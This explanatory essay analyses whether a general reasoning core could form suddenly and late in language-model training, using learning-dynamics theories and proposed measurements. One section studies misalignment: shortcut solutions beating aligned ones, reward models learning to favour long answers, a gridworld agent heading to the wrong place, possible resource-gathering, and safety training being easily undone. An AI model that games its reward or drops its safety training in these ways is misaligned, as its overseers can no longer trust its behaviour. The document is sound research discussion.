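A commenter on the post suggested a third possibility, a general process that builds special methods as it needs them. The post's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis already meant this. The idea is also close to the "heuristics generator", so the two sides are closer than you would expect from their labels. They still disagree about transfer. Improving a single universal method would help in every subject at once, while improving a process that builds special methods would mostly help the system learn each new subject faster, so its scores would not all jump together.

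One commenter on the essay about the least forgiving take pointed out that logic, planning, strategic games and language all once seemed to need a general core, and that engineers had managed each of them without one. The commenter added that very simple systems can be Turing-complete, so any threshold for generality could be low enough that AI passed it long ago. The commenter who explained the small language model's stages by parts that depend on one another thinks the behaviours that matter most spread over a large share of a network's weights, and that the network learns them gradually or in a huge number of tiny transitions that average out. This is an opinion about large models, not a measurement, though the quantization model shows how such an average could arise.

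### How late a single core could come

Suppose a reasoning core exists and behaves like one mode of a linear network. The mode equation implies that the time before a mode is learned is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, which depends on how much of the training data the mode explains. If reasoning makes up much of the data, a procedure that helps with most reasoning should therefore be strong and learned early. To take 100 times as long as a typical narrow skill, the core would need about a hundredth of the strength, and it would then remove only a ten-thousandth as much of the squared error. The theory therefore predicts that a core is learned late only if it hardly helps with the training data, even if people find it useful.

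A mode that is learned late because it is weak is also learned slowly. If its starting strength is a millionth of its final strength, and it reaches 10% of its final strength at step 1,000,000, it will reach 90% at about step 1,380,000. Smaller starting weights would delay the rise without changing how long it takes.

Stability also limits how few steps the rise can take. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds one divided by the strength of the strongest mode. At that limit, the strongest mode takes about two steps to rise from 10% to 90%, and a mode with a hundredth of its strength takes about 220. So a component can take over "within a few steps" only if it is about as strong as anything else the network learns, and the network would not normally learn such a component late.

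The exception is a core whose parts are useless without one another. The two-weight network can be extended to three weights in a row, all equal to w, with a target strength of 1. Each weight then grows at the rate w²(1 − w³). The table compares the two networks with all starting weights and the learning rate set to 0.001.

| Weights in a row | Steps before the output reaches 10% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
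|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,800 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 998,000 | 2,000 |

With three weights, nothing visible happens for almost a million steps, and then the network learns nearly everything in the next 2,000. This is the closest the theory comes to the leap Soares describes, and it needs no special assumption about intelligence.

The long plateau depends on plain gradient descent. At the start, the gradient for each of the three weights is one millionth, which is a hundred times the small constant that Adam adds to its divisor. Adam would therefore move the weights at nearly full speed, about 0.001 per step, and finish in roughly 1,000 steps with no long plateau. Developers of language models mostly train with Adam or similar rules, so slow growth from tiny weights is a poor reason to expect a reasoning core to form late.

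A faster optimiser does not help when the gradient gives no direction, as with the product of three inputs discussed earlier. If a core were useful only once several unrelated pieces fitted together, training would have to find the combination largely by chance. Of the possible reasons for a core to form late, this one is the most likely to apply in real training. The theory of leap complexity implies that the delay would be shorter if the data included simpler tasks that made each piece useful alone. Text written by people contains easy reasoning as well as hard reasoning, so each piece of a core would probably be of some use on its own.

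Missing prerequisites could also delay a core. On the multi-component view, a part grows at a rate proportional to the strength of the parts it depends on. If those parts develop gradually, the core starts to grow while they are partly formed. If they develop abruptly, the core can follow abruptly, as the induction heads in the small language model followed the previous-token heads.

### A core made of several parts

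Saddle-to-saddle learning adds one or a few units at a time, so a reasoning procedure that needs many units should be learned in several steps. For example, if a core has three modes with strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, each starting at one millionth, and τ = 1, the first mode begins to rise at time 5.8 and the last finishes at time 12.9. Learning the core therefore takes up more than half of the training time by then.

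The parts of a reasoning core would arrive together if their strengths were equal, or if the network had a single output and the parts left the first saddle as one combination. The second condition is unlikely to hold for language models, which have a separate output for every token in their vocabulary, and nothing suggests that the parts of a reasoning procedure would have equal strengths. Test scores could still change suddenly if they depended on all the parts, because the last part to arrive would complete the procedure. The earlier parts would already be in the network, where someone could find them.

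Nobody knows which layers of a transformer add units when its solution becomes more complex, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question open. This makes it hard to predict where the parts of a core would appear.

### A core that replaces many rules

The linear theory describes a network that adds components. A general procedure would presumably also make many narrow rules unnecessary, as the rotation procedure for modular addition made the memorised answers unnecessary. Singular learning theory can describe this kind of simplification.

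In the free energy formula, lower loss and a lower LLC both reduce a solution's free energy. A core that was lower on both than its rivals would therefore have lower free energy at every sample size for which the formula holds. If the network lacked such a core for a long time, the delay would have to come from gradient descent failing to reach it. Gradient descent can fail in this way. For example, it never took the superposition network from the pentagon to the hexagon.

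A core that is more complex than the few rules a network has learned so far can become the simpler solution as the network learns more rules. Suppose that each narrow rule adds 10 to the LLC, that a core has an LLC of 300, and that the core fits the data as well as the rules do. Twenty rules have a lower total LLC than the core, but once there are more than 30, the core's LLC is lower and a Bayesian learner should switch to it. The switch would be sharp, because each further rule multiplies the odds in the core's favour by n¹⁰, where n is the number of training examples, or by 10⁶⁰ for a million examples.

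A large language model has learned far more than 30 narrow skills. If these complexity values are roughly right, a Bayesian learner would have adopted the core long before. So either no such core exists, or its complexity is far more than a few hundred, or gradient descent cannot easily reach it. The example does not distinguish between these possibilities, and it leaves out the smaller terms of the formula.

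A simple general solution can also form early and then disappear. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Carroll and others on transformers that solve regression problems in context. The networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher estimated LLC. A core that formed early could disappear in the same way if memorising specifics reduced the loss further.

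Simpler rules could also prevent a core from forming at all. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which a simple feature and several more complex ones could each classify every example correctly. The networks relied only on the simple feature. Their performance stayed perfect when the complex features were scrambled, but fell to chance when the simple one was. Once the networks had learned the simple feature, almost no error remained from which to learn the others. A core would face the same obstacle wherever narrow rules already fit the data. Language models never fit all their training text, so some error always remains, but a reasoning core might not reduce it.

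### What a training run would show

Under these theories, a reasoning core is more likely to appear suddenly and late if its parts are useless separately, if the training data contain few easy tasks that reward one part alone, and if narrow rules fit most of the data. This is less likely if the core helps with many kinds of text from the start, if its parts have different strengths, and if the optimiser moves quickly through regions with small gradients. Most of these conditions are hard to check in advance, but measurements during training would differ depending on whether the core forms this way.

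| Measurement | One core arrives suddenly and late | Many separate skills |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on unrelated reasoning tests, with the data mixture unchanged | speed up between the same checkpoints | speed up at different times |
| Repeat runs with other random seeds | the date varies, but all the tests shift together | each test shifts on its own |
| Total loss | drops visibly, if the core helps with many tokens | falls smoothly |
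| LLC of the whole network | falls as the core replaces rules | mostly rises |
| Disabling the units that changed | harms all the reasoning tests | harms a few of them |
| Learning a new subject afterwards | faster than before | about as fast as before |

Comparing seeds would be the most informative test. Two skills can speed up together in one run by coincidence, or because they are about equally hard. If a core caused both, runs that acquired the core later would speed up later on both skills. The timing of single skills varies between seeds of the public Pythia models, so researchers could run this test on them, at least for simple reasoning.

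The LLC is weaker evidence, because it also fell in small transformers that were not acquiring anything like a core. The loss would help detect only a broad core, because a core that improves predictions of only a few tokens in each document might not noticeably lower it.

These measurements would miss the weak core that *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes, which forms before it affects behaviour. According to the essay, stopping a training run the moment the core appears would require frequent checks and interpretability tools that do not yet exist. Under the stagewise theories, the checks could be less frequent, because a core that forms late in training would probably take many steps to develop. Recognising the core would be harder, because researchers identified even the precursor of the small induction circuit only in hindsight.

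### When the simpler solution is the wrong one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the free energy formula to a different part of Soares's argument, the claim that good behaviour would fail to keep up. They suppose that the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss. A simpler solution might use shortcuts that give the right answer in most cases, with a slightly higher loss. When the number of training examples, n, is small, the posterior concentrates on the simpler solution. It shifts to the aligned solution only when n/ln n exceeds the difference in LLC between the two solutions divided by their difference in loss.

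Suppose the aligned solution's LLC is higher by 100, and the two solutions differ on only one example in 100, where the shortcut's loss is higher by 1. The average loss gap is 0.01, and the switch happens at about 117,000 examples. If they differ on one example in 10,000, the switch happens at about 16.6 million examples. If they never differ on the training data, the switch never happens. The cases that distinguish good behaviour from an imitation of it may be rare, so this mechanism could matter in practice.

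Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect such shortcuts because human values involve many exceptions and fine moral distinctions, which take more weights to represent than a rough rule. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* gives an example from chatbot training. A network that learns to score answers from human preferences may learn that longer answers are better, which is simpler than learning what makes an answer good. Further training on those scores then amplifies the preference for length.

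The same paper tests the idea on a small game. A network controls a mouse on an 11 by 11 grid and earns a reward for reaching the cheese. In some games the cheese is always in the top-left corner, and in others it can be anywhere. The network passed through three policies during training, and the researchers estimated the LLC of each across 25 runs.

| Policy | Average LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 |
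| Go to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret, the gap between the reward the mouse earns and the best possible reward, fell sharply at each change of policy, while the LLC rose. If training had stopped during the second policy, the mouse would have moved around the grid well but headed for the wrong place. When more of the games had randomly placed cheese and the penalty for slow routes was smaller, the runs went straight from the first policy to the third. During the third policy, the LLC fell gradually while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so a network can find a simpler version of a skill without any jump in performance.

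The argument gives Soares's asymmetry a measurable form. If a reasoning core is compact and human values are complex, the core has the lower LLC, and a Bayesian learner would adopt it from fewer examples. Capabilities would then come before alignment, as Soares fears. But a leap in abilities can overturn alignment training only if it comes afterwards, as it does in Soares's story. A core that forms early because it is simple would already be present when alignment training began, so developers could test the system's good behaviour with the core in place.

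The mechanism favours simple behaviour, whether good or bad. That could be a harmless habit or a broad rule such as following instructions. The paper on reinforcement learning counts as "misaligned" any policy that falls further short of the best reward than designers allow, which includes clumsy policies. It also suggests that a network might favour gathering resources because this could be simpler to represent than many tailored strategies, but the gridworld does not test this.

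Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. Their evidence that alignment is fragile comes from other researchers, who found that a little further training can easily undo safety training. This suggests that safety training makes only shallow changes. Pope expects the opposite of Soares on this question. Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and did not expect any pair to conflict catastrophically. Pope had not tested the pairs but proposed that researchers do so. Those tests would give more direct evidence on this disagreement than either theory does.

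### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in sequence

The theories mostly describe a network that trains on one kind of data from start to finish. Language models instead go through pretraining, then fine-tuning and often reinforcement learning. Each change of data changes the loss, so a point where training had almost stopped may no longer be flat.

A change of data can therefore bring out a mode that earlier training had left nearly invisible. For example, with τ = 1, a mode of strength 0.01 that starts at one millionth grows to only about 0.0004 after 300 units of time, and on the same data it would need another 160 units to reach half its final strength. If the developers then switch to data in which its strength is 1, it reaches half of that in 3.9 units. Someone watching test scores would see a sudden new ability soon after the switch. The rise would be fast because of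 the new data, but pretraining would also have shortened it, since a mode starting from one millionth would take 6.9 units on the new data.

Reinforcement learning can produce an even sharper rise than in the earlier example of amplification, which assumed that each round of training doubles the odds of the successful approach. If training instead adjusts the log-odds to increase the expected reward, and p is the probability that the model uses that approach, the log-odds grow at the rate p(1 − p), and p grows at the rate p²(1 − p)². While p is tiny, this is approximately p², the same equation that makes the largest attention head grow faster than the others. If p starts at 0.1%, it takes about 1,000 units of time to reach 10%, and only 27 more to reach 90%. Real training adjusts many weights at once, often with optimisers that shorten such waits, so these numbers are only illustrative.

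Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers have observed stagelike learning curves in reinforcement learning, which their own theory does not cover. The reinforcement-learning version of singular learning theory does, but its main theorem requires that no sequence of events yield more reward than the best expected reward from its starting point. This condition holds when the environment is deterministic and the network can represent the best policy, but generally not when chance affects the outcome. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a further challenge for their approach, because the model's actions determine the data it learns from.
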